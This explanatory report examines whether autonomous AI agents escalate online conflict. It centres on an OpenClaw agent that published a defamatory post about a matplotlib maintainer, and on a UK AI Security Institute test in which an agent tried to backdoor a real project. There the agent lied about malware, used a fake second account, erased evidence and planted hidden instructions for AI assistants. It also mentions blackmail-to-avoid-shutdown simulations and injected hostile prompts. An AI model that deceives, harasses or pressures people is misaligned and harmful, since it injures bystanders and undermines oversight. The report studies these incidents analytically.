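# Could autonomous AI agents escalate conflict online? The documented cases and what they show

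## What the worry is and what would count as escalation

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and a schedule so it can carry out many steps without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and can stop it. During 2026 many operators gave agents access to real accounts, and some agents acted against people. One published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. Other agents hacked computer systems without human supervision (PBS News, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, 2026).

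Some experts fear that autonomous AI agents will change how people quarrel online. An agent can research a person, publish what it finds and answer every reply at any hour. If enough agents did this, online conflict could become more frequent, harsher or wider.

Sameer Hinduja, a criminologist at Florida Atlantic University and co-director of the Cyberbullying Research Center, made the core of the argument in May 2023, more than two years before the current generation of personal agents. He wrote for the center that harassing someone by hand takes time, creativity and effort, and that the attacks have to come one after another. Automation removes that limit. It also makes the attacks more personal, because a model can go through everything a target has posted in minutes, while a malicious person might need days or weeks. The model can then write threats that mention real places, recent events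 and private details. Hinduja thought it "only a matter of time" before autonomous conversational agents became a main vehicle for harassment.

His point about reach also applies when people write the abuse. In a passage in the Berkman Klein Center's *Thinking Through Generative AI Harms Among Users on Online Platforms* (2023), he described AI-made accounts that like, share and comment on hateful posts by human users, so that more people see them. In MIT Technology Review's "Online harassment is entering its AI era" (March 2026), he paired the concern about reach with one about conscience, that agents have nothing like the shame or second thoughts that make some people stop.

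The conscience point is harder to assess than the one about reach. Human harassers get bored, feel ashamed or worry about getting caught, and an agent does none of this. But developers train most commercial models to refuse some harmful requests, so an agent built on one still has some restraint. Whether those refusals hold during a particular quarrel has to be tested. Much of the 2023 article was also prediction. Hinduja said he had not yet seen a news story about AI dogpiling, where a crowd of accounts piles abuse on one target, but thought it reasonable to assume that it would happen.

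His argument is mostly about people who use AI as a weapon, but an agent could also turn hostile when nobody asked it to. Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom the agent attacked, thinks the two threats can coexist. In the fourth post of his series on The Shamblog, he wrote that personalised harassment is now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". Of these three claims, "effective" needs the most support, because abuse that everybody ignores doesn't escalate anything.

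Daily Maverick's *Forget future existential threats* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that alarm over rogue agents may distract from what people already do to women and sexual minorities with AI. It cites the view of Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, that AI companies stir up fears of extinction to avoid talking about real harms. It also cites a 2025 Oxford Internet Institute study that found nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, with 96% of those analysed aimed at identifiable women. People can use such models without any agent. The piece agrees with Hinduja about how AI can increase abuse, though, so the dispute is mainly about who will be behind it. It quotes Daniela Schnidrig, who wrote a report for the Association for Progressive Communications, on harassment campaigns that once needed an organised human effort and can now run at a volume and with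 a persistence that used to be impossible or very costly.

### How an agent works

An agent is a language model, which turns text into more text, plus the ordinary software around it. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent on one's own machine, is the most important such software in the 2026 cases.

*Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's official documentation, describes how an agent handles a message. The software assembles a text for the model from standing instructions, the agent's own files and the conversation so far. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, for example to search the web, edit a file or post a comment. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, and the software saves the session.

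The whole cycle can run without a person involved. OpenClaw does let operators install add-on code that inspects each tool call and can block it before it runs.

Scheduled wake-ups, which OpenClaw calls heartbeats, let an agent act without waiting for someone to message it. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the software wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of login), around the clock unless the operator sets active hours. Each time, it sends the model a fixed prompt as though a user had typed it.

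OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) records that in January 2026 the default version of that prompt told the agent to consider outstanding tasks and to check on its human sometimes during the day. An agent whose work someone had just rejected could plausibly have treated the rejection as an outstanding task and returned to it half an hour later. The developers have since narrowed the default, which now tells the agent not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats and to stay silent if nothing needs attention. Operators who want a more active agent have to set that up themselves.

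The model starts each session with no recollection of the last, so the agent keeps notes in files and rereads them. In a template for operators, OpenClaw suggests that the agent review its daily notes every few days and move what is worth keeping into a long-term file. An agent that records a quarrel in its notes can resume it a week later. The same template lists work that the agent may do without asking, including checking on projects and pushing its own changes to a code repository. Some people host their websites from such repositories, so pushing a change there also publishes it.

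An OpenClaw agent's personality and rules come from its soul file, a plain-text file named SOUL.md. The agent reads it at the start of every session, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents* by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University. The standard version, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, includes the instruction "Have opinions" and encourages the agent to disagree and have preferences. It also invites the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is, and to tell the user when it does. An operator who finds the result too bland can paste in a ready-made prompt from OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*. The prompt has the agent rewrite its own file to add strong opinions and remove any rule that sounds corporate. The guide warns, however, that the tone has to suit the setting when the agent replies in public.

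None of this tells the agent to be hostile. The current template tells it to check before taking public actions that nobody requested, and an earlier wording in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md* told it to be careful with emails, tweets and anything public. But these are instructions in a prompt, which a model usually follows and sometimes doesn't. A block on a tool call is enforced in code, so it holds regardless of what the model writes. The agent can also edit the file, so the personality an operator approved one week may not be the one running the next.

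The best-known case took place in open-source software, where anyone may propose a change to a project by opening a pull request. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reviews the proposal and accepts or closes it. Willison (2026), a programmer who commented on the case, calls sorting and reviewing pull requests a "thankless task". Coding agents have added to this work, because a proposal that takes an agent minutes to write still takes a maintainer an evening to review. Shambaugh's project, the Python plotting library matplotlib, responded by requiring that new code have a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change (Shambaugh, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, The Shamblog, 2026). Maintainers therefore reject agents' proposals in public and under their own names, and anyone can search years of their past decisions, so a rejection can easily lead to a personal grievance.

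### The three measures of escalation

A conflict escalates when it grows in frequency, severity or number of parties. A hypothetical dispute shows how these differ. Ruth, who moderates a hiking forum, deletes a trail report that describes a closed path as open. An agent had posted the report for its operator, Tom. On his own, Tom would have sent Ruth one irritable message and forgotten about it.

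The conflict grows in frequency if the agent sends Ruth that same irritable message forty times in a week, on the forum, by email and under her holiday photographs, even though no single message is worse than Tom's would have been. It grows in severity if the agent writes only once but names Ruth's employer and threatens to send the employer a complaint about her. The number of parties grows if the agent writes one mild message and posts copies of it on three other forums, where a dozen hikers who had never heard of Ruth take sides, and two of them run agents that begin to reply as well.

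The measures can also move in opposite directions. If Ruth blocks the agent after its threat, the dispute has become more severe but has also ended. An adversarial act is an act by an agent against someone's interests. A vicious attack that nobody answers is an adversarial act, and it may be much more severe than what came before, but it does not start a spiral, because in a spiral hostile acts provoke further hostile acts. The average number that each one provokes, called the reply ratio, determines whether a conflict dies out or keeps growing.

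Parties are the hardest of the three to count. Hinduja imagined software that constantly generates new chatbots to abuse one person, and false reports to a platform that seem to come from many users. If one operator gave one instruction, all those accounts are a single party, even though the victim sees a crowd. Fifty agents that each joined when they could have stayed out are much closer to fifty parties.

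It is also hard to show that an agent caused a dispute to escalate, because people escalate forum quarrels without software too. Comparing the second week of Ruth's dispute with the first is enough to show that it grew, but showing that it grew because an agent was involved requires some idea of what Tom would have done alone, and real cases rarely provide that. Most of the confident claims in this area treat evidence that a dispute grew as evidence that the agent made it grow.

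### What different kinds of evidence can show

The evidence comes in three grades, and they are good for different things.

Deployed agents are agents in ordinary use on real accounts, outside any test. They provide the only direct evidence that something happens in the world, where a real target is harmed. But it is hard to know what the agent did by itself, because an operator may have steered it, written the hostile text or approved it, and outsiders seldom have the full logs. Screenshots of conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, led some people to talk of an AI takeover. LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, notes that this talk cooled as evidence of human orchestration came out. Even after the operator in the matplotlib case came forward, Shambaugh could not settle exactly how the attack came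 about, and he argued that the answer ultimately did not matter. He may be right about the danger to the next target, but the answer matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether agents start conflicts or only carry out ones that people start. Deployed cases also reach the public because they are striking, so a handful of them gives almost no indication of how common such conduct is.

Test agents are agents that a laboratory or institute runs to measure what they do. Some of them work on the real internet, where they may deal with real websites and people. The researchers know the instructions and can keep a complete record, which removes most of the doubt about who did what. But they also choose the task, and they sometimes switch safeguards off. Such a test can show that an agent is capable of a hostile act and what led up to it, but not how often agents with ordinary tasks and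 safeguards would do the same.

In a closed simulation, the people, emails and consequences are all invented. Researchers can run the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail to see whether the agent's conduct changes, which isolates causes better than any other method. The drawback is that simulations are less realistic. When the AI developer Anthropic found that models in its internal tests would resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, the company called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, as Shambaugh himself acknowledges. If an agent makes threats in a third of simulated runs, that rate applies only to that scenario and cannot be used to estimate how often agents make threats on the internet. Simulations may also leave out ways a real person could respond, such as laughing, logging off or calling a lawyer.

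Six questions make cases from such different settings comparable:

- Who was the target? A threat against a person is a different matter from a move against another agent, even if the two look alike in a log.
- Who set the goal? Usually an operator or a researcher did, but an agent that edits its own soul file may have changed the goal along the way.
- Did anyone instruct the hostile act? An operator may ask for a piece of code to be accepted and never mention the reviewer. If the agent then attacks the reviewer, the goal came from the operator and the attack did not.
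- How did the other side reply? Silence, a joke and a counter-attack lead to very different second weeks.
- Did the conflict grow, and on which of the three measures?
- What stopped it? It might have been a block by the target, a platform's ban, the operator's switch or the end of a test.

The last of these is easy to neglect, because a dispute that is over no longer looks dangerous. But in ordinary use, where a dispute stops can depend on one inattentive person. Shambaugh describes operators who start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has done. He points out that no company can shut the agents down centrally for them, because the agents run on a mix of commercial and open models, using free software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

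## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

The agent went by the name MJ Rathbun and worked under the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a compilation of the account's public traces, dates the account to 31 January 2026. By mid-February the agent had copied 26 projects, many of them in computational chemistry, and had a website with a busy blog. According to its profile, it looked for and fixed small bugs in scientific software. Its name fits OpenClaw's lobster theme, since the original Mary Jane Rathbun was a Smithsonian zoologist who described more than a thousand species of crustacean.

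On 10 February the agent opened pull request 31132 at matplotlib, proposing a small change to make the code faster. In three places, matplotlib joined lists of numbers into a table with a function that is slow because it interleaves the values in memory. The agent replaced it with a function that copies each list in one block and then treats the rows of the result as columns. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's own write-up of the affair, gives the time per operation as 20.63 microseconds before the change and 13.18 after, a reduction of 36%, or about 7 microseconds.

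Shambaugh closed the request, noting that the contributor was an OpenClaw agent according to its website and that the issue was for human contributors. Matplotlib's human-in-the-loop policy would have been reason enough, but the issue was also labeled "Good first issue", which the project uses for easy tasks so beginners can learn to contribute. On The Shamblog, he explained that he had found the speed-up himself and spent longer describing and measuring it than he would have needed to make the change. He had left it undone so that a newcomer could do it.

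The agent's reply went up about 30 to 40 minutes later, by Longterm Wiki's estimate. *Two Hours of War*, which the agent wrote as a work report, describes the steps it took. Under the label "Research the target", it used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and his history at matplotlib. It found at least seven of his performance improvements that the project had accepted. It then wrote a post about him, published it on its website and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The first link was wrong, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again. As Willison quotes it, the comment ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

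The write-up is a second hostile post. In it, the agent filed the first post under "Counterattack", attributed Shambaugh's decision to ego and drew the lesson "Fight back". The next steps it listed included watching for a response from Shambaugh, possibly appealing to the other maintainers, and documenting future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

The agent then apologised in a third post, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". It wrote that it had crossed a line, and promised to read project guidelines more carefully and to comment on the work rather than the people. Mossdorf's *WTF*, an article for the German technology site heise, dates the apology to the day after the attack, while Longterm Wiki dates it to the same day. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

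### What the post alleged

The agent's first post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh complained in his first account on The Shamblog that the agent had ignored context and presented hallucinated details as truth. But some of its claims were accurate, and this mixture is part of why the post persuaded some readers.

| The agent's claim | How it holds up |
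|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the request because an AI agent had sent it. | True. He gave that as his reason and raised no technical objection at the time. |
| AI agents aren't welcome as contributors. | Overstated. The policy asks for a person who can show that they understand the change. |
| He is a hypocrite, because matplotlib accepted his own 25% speed-up and he refused one of 36%. | Misleading. He had found the 36% speed-up and set it aside for a beginner. |
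| Nothing was wrong with the code. | Doubtful. The maintainers later judged the gain too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having. |
| He felt threatened, asked himself what his own value was, and lashed out. | Invented. The agent had no source for what he was thinking. |

The last claim was the most harmful. The agent introduced it as what it thought had happened, but then wrote Shambaugh's supposed worries as a monologue in quotation marks and treated them as real in the next line. It went on to say that he was protecting his "little fiefdom" out of insecurity, and called the rejection discrimination. A reader who checked only the first claim in the table would have found it correct.

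The agent also searched beyond GitHub. According to Longterm Wiki, it used Shambaugh's personal blog and hobby projects to argue that he was "better than this". The projects included topographic maps and computer models of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical device. These details were harmless, and he had published them himself. But the agent could search without knowing whether what it found would be harmless, and Shambaugh asked what it would have done with something he wanted to hide.

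The maintainer compares his case to blackmail experiments in which models threatened to release a secret. This agent published its attack immediately, so it had nothing left to bargain with. It tried to shame him into accepting the code, which is a cruder kind of pressure, and it failed.

### The operator's account

Six days after the attack, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously. Shambaugh quotes their account at length in the fourth post on The Shamblog. The operator had wanted to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific open-source projects, and thought of it as "a kind of social experiment". The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't access the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything the agent was doing.

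These precautions protected the operator but not the people whose projects the agent visited. They also make the case harder to investigate, because even a company willing to open its records would have only part of the evidence.

The operator had the agent set up and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions of its name, looking for projects, opening pull requests and responding to issues. The agent may have come back to a rejected request because the rejection mentioned it, a scheduled check found the mention, and it had a standing instruction to respond.

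The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. In some, the operator asked what code the agent had fixed or whether the blog had any updates. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". I think the operator was more than merely absent, since they were telling the agent to reply without checking with them.

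When the agent reported a comment and waited, its operator had a chance to step in, but the operator told it to stop waiting. The agent may also have saved that instruction in its notes, and the instruction would then have applied to every later comment.

The operator had told the agent to blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub, so that they could read the blog when they liked instead of answering messages. Longterm Wiki counts 26 posts between 8 and 12 February. The agent was therefore already in the habit of writing publicly about its obstacles, and nobody read the drafts. A post about a rejected pull request was ordinary work for it, but attacking a person was unusual. OpenClaw would have let the operator install code that held each public post for approval, but that would have defeated the purpose of an agent that needed so little attention.

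The operator denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it went up. But one sentence among these denials, as published, appears to contradict them: "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing, and the operator's writing has many other slips.

The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the angry reactions to its comment. That brief instruction may have been enough to prompt the agent's apology, but the order of events isn't clear, and the agent may instead have been responding to what the maintainers wrote on GitHub.

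The operator did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in how the experiment would turn out. He had written three long posts about the harm by the time the operator apologised to him. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the apology was conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" him.

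### The soul file

The operator also released the agent's soul file, which Shambaugh reprints on The Shamblog. He found it remarkable mainly for being so ordinary. Getting a commercial model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's training with layers of role-play or strings of odd characters. The file is a page of plain English with some swearing, and it contains no such tricks.

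The opening lines describe the agent as important and as a "scientific programming God". Several of the instructions that follow closely match the attack. The agent should have strong opinions, stop hedging, call things out and champion free speech. It should also be resourceful and search for what it needs, which is how it got Shambaugh's contribution history. The closest match is the instruction, under the heading "Don't stand down", not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and to push back when necessary. When a stranger rejects such a character's work for coming from a machine, a model that has to continue the story could easily write an essay on prejudice.

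Only one rule limited all this. The agent was not to be "an asshole" or leak anything private, and everything else was allowed. Another line called for charm over cruelty but ruled out sugarcoating. On any ordinary reading, the ban on being an asshole forbids the post. But the agent had to decide what counted, and in most of the writing that models learn from, the person who exposes discrimination is in the right. Once the agent had described the rejection as discrimination, the ban did little to restrain it. The ban on leaks didn't apply because everything the agent used was already public, and the rule allowed anything it didn't forbid.

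Something is also missing. The file has no equivalent of the caution about public posts in OpenClaw's earlier standard version.

Even so, the file doesn't fully account for what happened. The agent didn't follow every line, since it wrote 1,100 words despite the instruction "Brevity is mandatory". Theahura, a writer Shambaugh quotes, suspected that the lines about being a god and about free speech played a part, but called the whole configuration "very tame". To find out which lines mattered, a researcher could give the same file to the same models, reject their code a few hundred times, and remove one line at a time.

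### Shambaugh's three explanations

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, writing and publishing the post without the operator ordering, reading or approving it. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretending to be an agent wrote the post by hand or with an ordinary chatbot.

The least supported explanation is that a person was pretending to be an agent. There was some reason to suspect this, because nothing quite like this attack had happened before and people were known to be posing as agents on Moltbook at the time, but the activity data strongly suggest that software ran the account. Shambaugh published the account's activity record on The Shamblog after a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract it. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night,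 for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours in. The agent also researched and wrote two posts of about a thousand words each faster than a person could have done by hand.

The writing also offers smaller clues. The agent's posts have the usual signs of machine-written prose, while the operator's statement rambles and contains spelling mistakes. The operator's apostrophes are curly, the kind a word processor produces, and the agent's are straight.

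None of this shows whose idea the attack was. The operator could have sent the agent a message at any point in those 59 hours, and an agent acting on an order would have left much the same trail. To choose between the first two explanations, Shambaugh has to rely on evidence of a different kind:

- The operator denies giving the order, and the soul file they released matches the one the agent published on its blog, apart from a few missing lines at the end.
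- The agent wrote in a GitHub comment that it received corrective guidance only after the incident.
- The agent apologised and did not go on to attack others, which would be odd behaviour for a troll's tool.
- The attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was minding the site.
- Nobody had much reason to expect the post to become famous.

Most of these arguments that the agent acted on its own are weaker than they look. The denial is in the operator's interest, and the operator could also have invented the soul file and put it on the blog. The agent's comment is unreliable because in it the agent also named its own account as the party that had deployed it, and Shambaugh advises against giving the comment much weight. An operator who liked the attack would have left it online, as an absent one would. An operator who ordered the attack and then got scared might well have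 ordered the apology. The argument about fame is stronger, because the agent was one obscure account among many.

In support of the second explanation, Shambaugh cites the operator's anonymity, the lukewarm apology, the six-day wait and the hype around OpenClaw, which gave people a reason to pretend their own mischief was an agent's. Money was another possible motive. Somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story taking off on the discussion site Hacker News, though Shambaugh thinks this was more likely the work of outsiders seeking a quick profit.

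His 5% estimate for a pretender is based on good data, but the split between 75% and 20% is mostly a judgement about motives, and a reasonable person could choose a very different one.

Several sceptics questioned whether the agent was autonomous. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* held that nobody could tell from public information whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. In a comment on Schneier's blog post *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg objected that we can't call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. His objection is still fair, because the operator has released a soul file and a few messages but no complete log of what the agent received and did.

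A reader of Shambaugh's blog who signs as Évelyne proposed an explanation between his second and third. She found the attack too different in tone from the agent's other posts, and suggested that the operator was role-playing through the agent and took the rejection of the character personally. Her theory explains why the post was so heated. However, someone so invested seems unlikely to have answered the agent's questions with a bored five-word reply, so the operator's messages count against her theory if they are genuine.

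Shambaugh argued that the agent's readiness to write a hit piece was alarming even if a person had prompted it. He wrote on The Shamblog that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites. A commenter replied that a person would have asked for an emotional response to discrimination rather than a hit piece, and that a model might well write one. The commenter is probably right about how people phrase such requests. The same reasoning also supports the explanation that the agent acted on its own, because an agent that frames its own task as a protest against discrimination doesn't run into a refusal either.

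Shambaugh also splits the first explanation into two versions. In one, the operator wrote a combative soul file, and the attack was a foreseeable result of carelessness. The misspellings in "Your a scientific programming God" and "1st ammendment" support this, because they look like a person's typing. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote the file itself. The standard file includes an invitation to edit it, and many of the lines read as if a machine wrote them. The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added, and recalls that the agent spent time on Moltbook early on.

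He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two, and that the operator wrote a few lines, the agent made some edits, and the operator supervised it only loosely. Dated copies of the soul file would settle much of this, and Shambaugh had asked for them before the operator came forward. The difference matters for prevention because an operator can avoid writing a combative file, but someone has to keep rereading it to notice if the agent's edits are gradually making it combative.

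### What the agent escalated and what people did

The agent sharply increased the severity of the dispute by itself. Shambaugh had declined a few lines of code in one sentence, without criticising anyone, and the agent responded with a hostile essay about his character. It also increased the frequency of hostile messages by commenting on GitHub and publishing a second hostile post. Shambaugh's statement that the agent carried out no other attacks is true only if the second post counts as part of the first attack. The quarrel ended after the apology. Shambaugh had replied publicly without abuse, and the agent did not resume its attacks.

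People drew in nearly everyone else who got involved. According to Longterm Wiki, the story reached the top of Hacker News and drew about 1,500 comments across two threads. The pull request collected more than 180 comments before the maintainers locked it, and the agent's comment there got 245 thumbs-down and seven thumbs-up. Shambaugh wrote a post to get his version out quickly, which also spread the story. He could hardly have defended himself without spreading it.

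The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online supported the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog and readers hadn't seen his account or the full GitHub thread. He took this as proof that the attack had been effective, and pointed out that checking a claim takes far more work than making one.

Shambaugh's figure is an impression from the comments he happened to read. It also combines people who sympathized with the agent's complaint and people who believed its claims about his insecurity. One reader of his blog argued that he should have rejected the code for its performance problems without mentioning the contributor's identity, and that a human contributor would also have been angry. A person can hold that view without believing that Shambaugh is insecure. The figure shows that the post won sympathy for the agent's complaint, but not how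 many people came to think worse of him.

Other people targeted the agent. In the comments on The Shamblog, a reader, Kim Bruning, reported that people had filled the agent's pages with a string of text that makes Anthropic's Claude models stop responding, and had repeatedly tried to slip it hostile instructions. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research the case, they often broke off. The planted text is a more likely cause than his own explanation, which was that safety filters were reacting to a sensitive subject. Bruning found the people in the affair more frightening than the agent. Cryptocurrency promoters also contacted the agent, and one urged it to claim about $57,000 that a "community" had supposedly set aside for it. According to Longterm Wiki, the agent had been closing such messages as spam.

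On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the case containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. 404 Media reports that Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, took responsibility. He had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistakenly used a ChatGPT paraphrase of the blog instead of Shambaugh's words. Shambaugh's site blocks AI tools, and he guessed that the chatbot had made up plausible quotations because it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, later called the episode a "serious failure of our standards" and apologised to Shambaugh.

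The invented quotations put more false material about Shambaugh into circulation, but they weren't an attack. They made him sound sensible, if rather bland, and no agent had acted on its own. They show how ordinary carelessness can add more machine-written falsehoods to a dispute about them. Some readers then took the retraction to mean that the underlying story was false, so Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it.

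He also thought that Ars Technica had shown how accountability should work. The people who made the mistake were named, heard from more than 1,300 commenters, and had a reputation to repair. No identifiable person stood behind MJ Rathbun's apology. The agent could promise to behave better, but a new file or a different model could undo that promise overnight.

The attack failed to get the code accepted, and Shambaugh judged that his quick reply had worked "for now". He was unusually well prepared, since he knew how OpenClaw agents operate, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and could spend hours that day writing a response. He expects the next thousand targets to be less ready. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* relays his main worry, that a program screening job applicants may one day find the agent's post and report him as a prejudiced hypocrite.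 This is still a prediction, though the Ars Technica episode makes it more plausible that software will garble the story.

Whether the dispute grew because an agent was involved depends on whether the operator ordered the attack. If nobody ordered it, there would have been no quarrel without the agent, since the operator had shown no interest in matplotlib's decision and Shambaugh had never heard of the operator. If the operator did order it, the agent mainly made the attack faster, did the research, and let the operator publish under a name other than their own. In either case, it took people to turn one hostile blog post into an international news story.

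Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record. By the time he published the operator's version of events, crabby-rathbun was no longer active on GitHub.

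## Test agents that pressured people who stood in their way

MJ Rathbun's operator never released a complete log, so outsiders can't rule out that a person ordered the attack on Shambaugh. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has transcripts of a July 2026 case in which another agent pressured an open-source maintainer. AISI had given that agent its task, which didn't mention the maintainer.

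In the test, agents had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tested seven models on two such networks, in 122 runs. The institute gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

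Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, took 17 of those actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

These figures aren't a fair comparison between models. The security news site The Hacker News points out in *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) that AISI has not shown that it tested the models under matching conditions. The actions also weren't independent, since one Mythos 5 agent took most of them and the GPT-5.6 Sol agent used credentials that a Mythos 5 agent had left behind.

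### The campaign against a maintainer

The most serious run lasted about 34 hours. The agent searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found a developer's public software project whose name matched one of them. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's own network records. Neither developer had anything to do with AISI or the test.

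The agent tried to slip malicious code into the project. It researched the maintainers, worked out when its target was likely to be online, and opened a pull request that combined the malicious code with a genuine bug fix.

A bystander warned publicly that the request contained malware. The agent denied it and rewrote the record of its changes to remove the evidence. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software and say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. From the first account, the agent thanked the second for its "independent verification". A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), includes a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account so that the post "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

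The agent also wrote privately to both maintainers under invented identities and sent them five file transfers, two with malicious code and three with only attempts to persuade someone to accept the request. KC, a commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog who went through the report's tables, wrote that one message to a Danish-speaking maintainer had a Danish sign-off. The agent also left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants and a false notice to other agents that the request had been approved.

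By the time the maintainer closed the request, the agent had gone through three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after somebody caught it, and had considered returning under a new identity.

The contributor and the satisfied user in this thread were the same agent, but a reader would have seen them as separate parties in a four-way disagreement with a doubter and a maintainer. The dispute did become more frequent and more severe, but much of the apparent increase in the number of parties was fake.

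The people warned each other and said no to the agent, but they never retaliated. The agent responded by trying again. A reply ratio would miss most of this, because a refusal isn't a hostile act. One side can escalate a conflict alone for as long as it keeps pursuing its goal.

The bystander and the maintainer kept the suspicious code out of the project, after the bystander had tested it in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff then noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and ended the campaign, along with all the other runs, within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the test in real time. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it judged that several cases came close to causing harm, because the outcome depended on people being careful.

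### How a person becomes an obstacle

The agent's goal was to find data on a simulated network. The maintainers had nothing to do with that goal at first, but they became relevant through a series of practical steps.

The agent had a hard goal, and the test's standing prompt, as quoted in KC, included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". When its attempts on the network failed, it decided that a machine inside the exercise would eventually install an update of the infected software, which would let the agent in. This was wrong, because nothing connected the software to the exercise. The agent's next step now depended on one person, the maintainer, who had to approve the code.

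An agent blocked by a locked server looks for a password or a flaw. When a person's judgement blocks it, the equivalent is to persuade, deceive or wear down that person. The agent treated the bystander's warning as another problem to solve, and used a false witness to counter it.

An agent can pressure people without having a grievance. MJ Rathbun wrote about prejudice and fighting back, and its soul file encouraged that tone. The Mythos 5 agent was polite, offered a working bug fix and thanked its supposed reviewer. Toning down an agent's personality might therefore prevent some attacks like the one on Shambaugh, but not pressure like the Mythos 5 agent's.

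AISI attributes this behavior partly to the agent's persistence and the difficulty of the task. In a number of runs, AISI had also given the agents the wrong prompt, which led them to believe no solution existed within the scope of the task. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

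AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave strangers alone or to avoid social engineering (tricking people into granting access). It says these instructions hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. According to Out-Law, AISI's technical report lists five possible factors, including the disabled safeguards. The Hacker News reports that the institute had planned tighter network controls since April but postponed them to build harder tests.

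Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers. Schneier read the published prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models had broken no rules but had found loopholes by taking the wording literally.

Willison's objection explains how the agent could reach strangers and why nothing blocked it. It explains less well why this agent chose to deceive them, when agents in 112 of the 122 runs took no unsanctioned action. Schneier's reading fits a few of the answers Mythos 5 gave when AISI questioned it afterwards. The task included a list of forbidden targets, and those answers treated the maintainer's absence from the list as a sign that targeting him or her was allowed. People who write such lists leave out strangers on the internet because they expect everyone to know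 not to target them.

### Whether the agent thought the people were real

A cyber exercise can be full of invented companies and staff, so an agent might mistake a real developer for a fictional one. AISI's first report did not settle whether this had happened. The transcripts contained evidence for both answers. At one stage the agent ruled out an attack on a public software registry because it would cause real harm. Shortly before it opened the malicious request, it concluded that GitHub was probably real. This evidence came only from summaries of the model's reasoning, which may not have been faithful.

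AISI's researchers returned to the question in October with the full reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident from just before the agent submitted its code, using a simulated internet so that nobody could be harmed.

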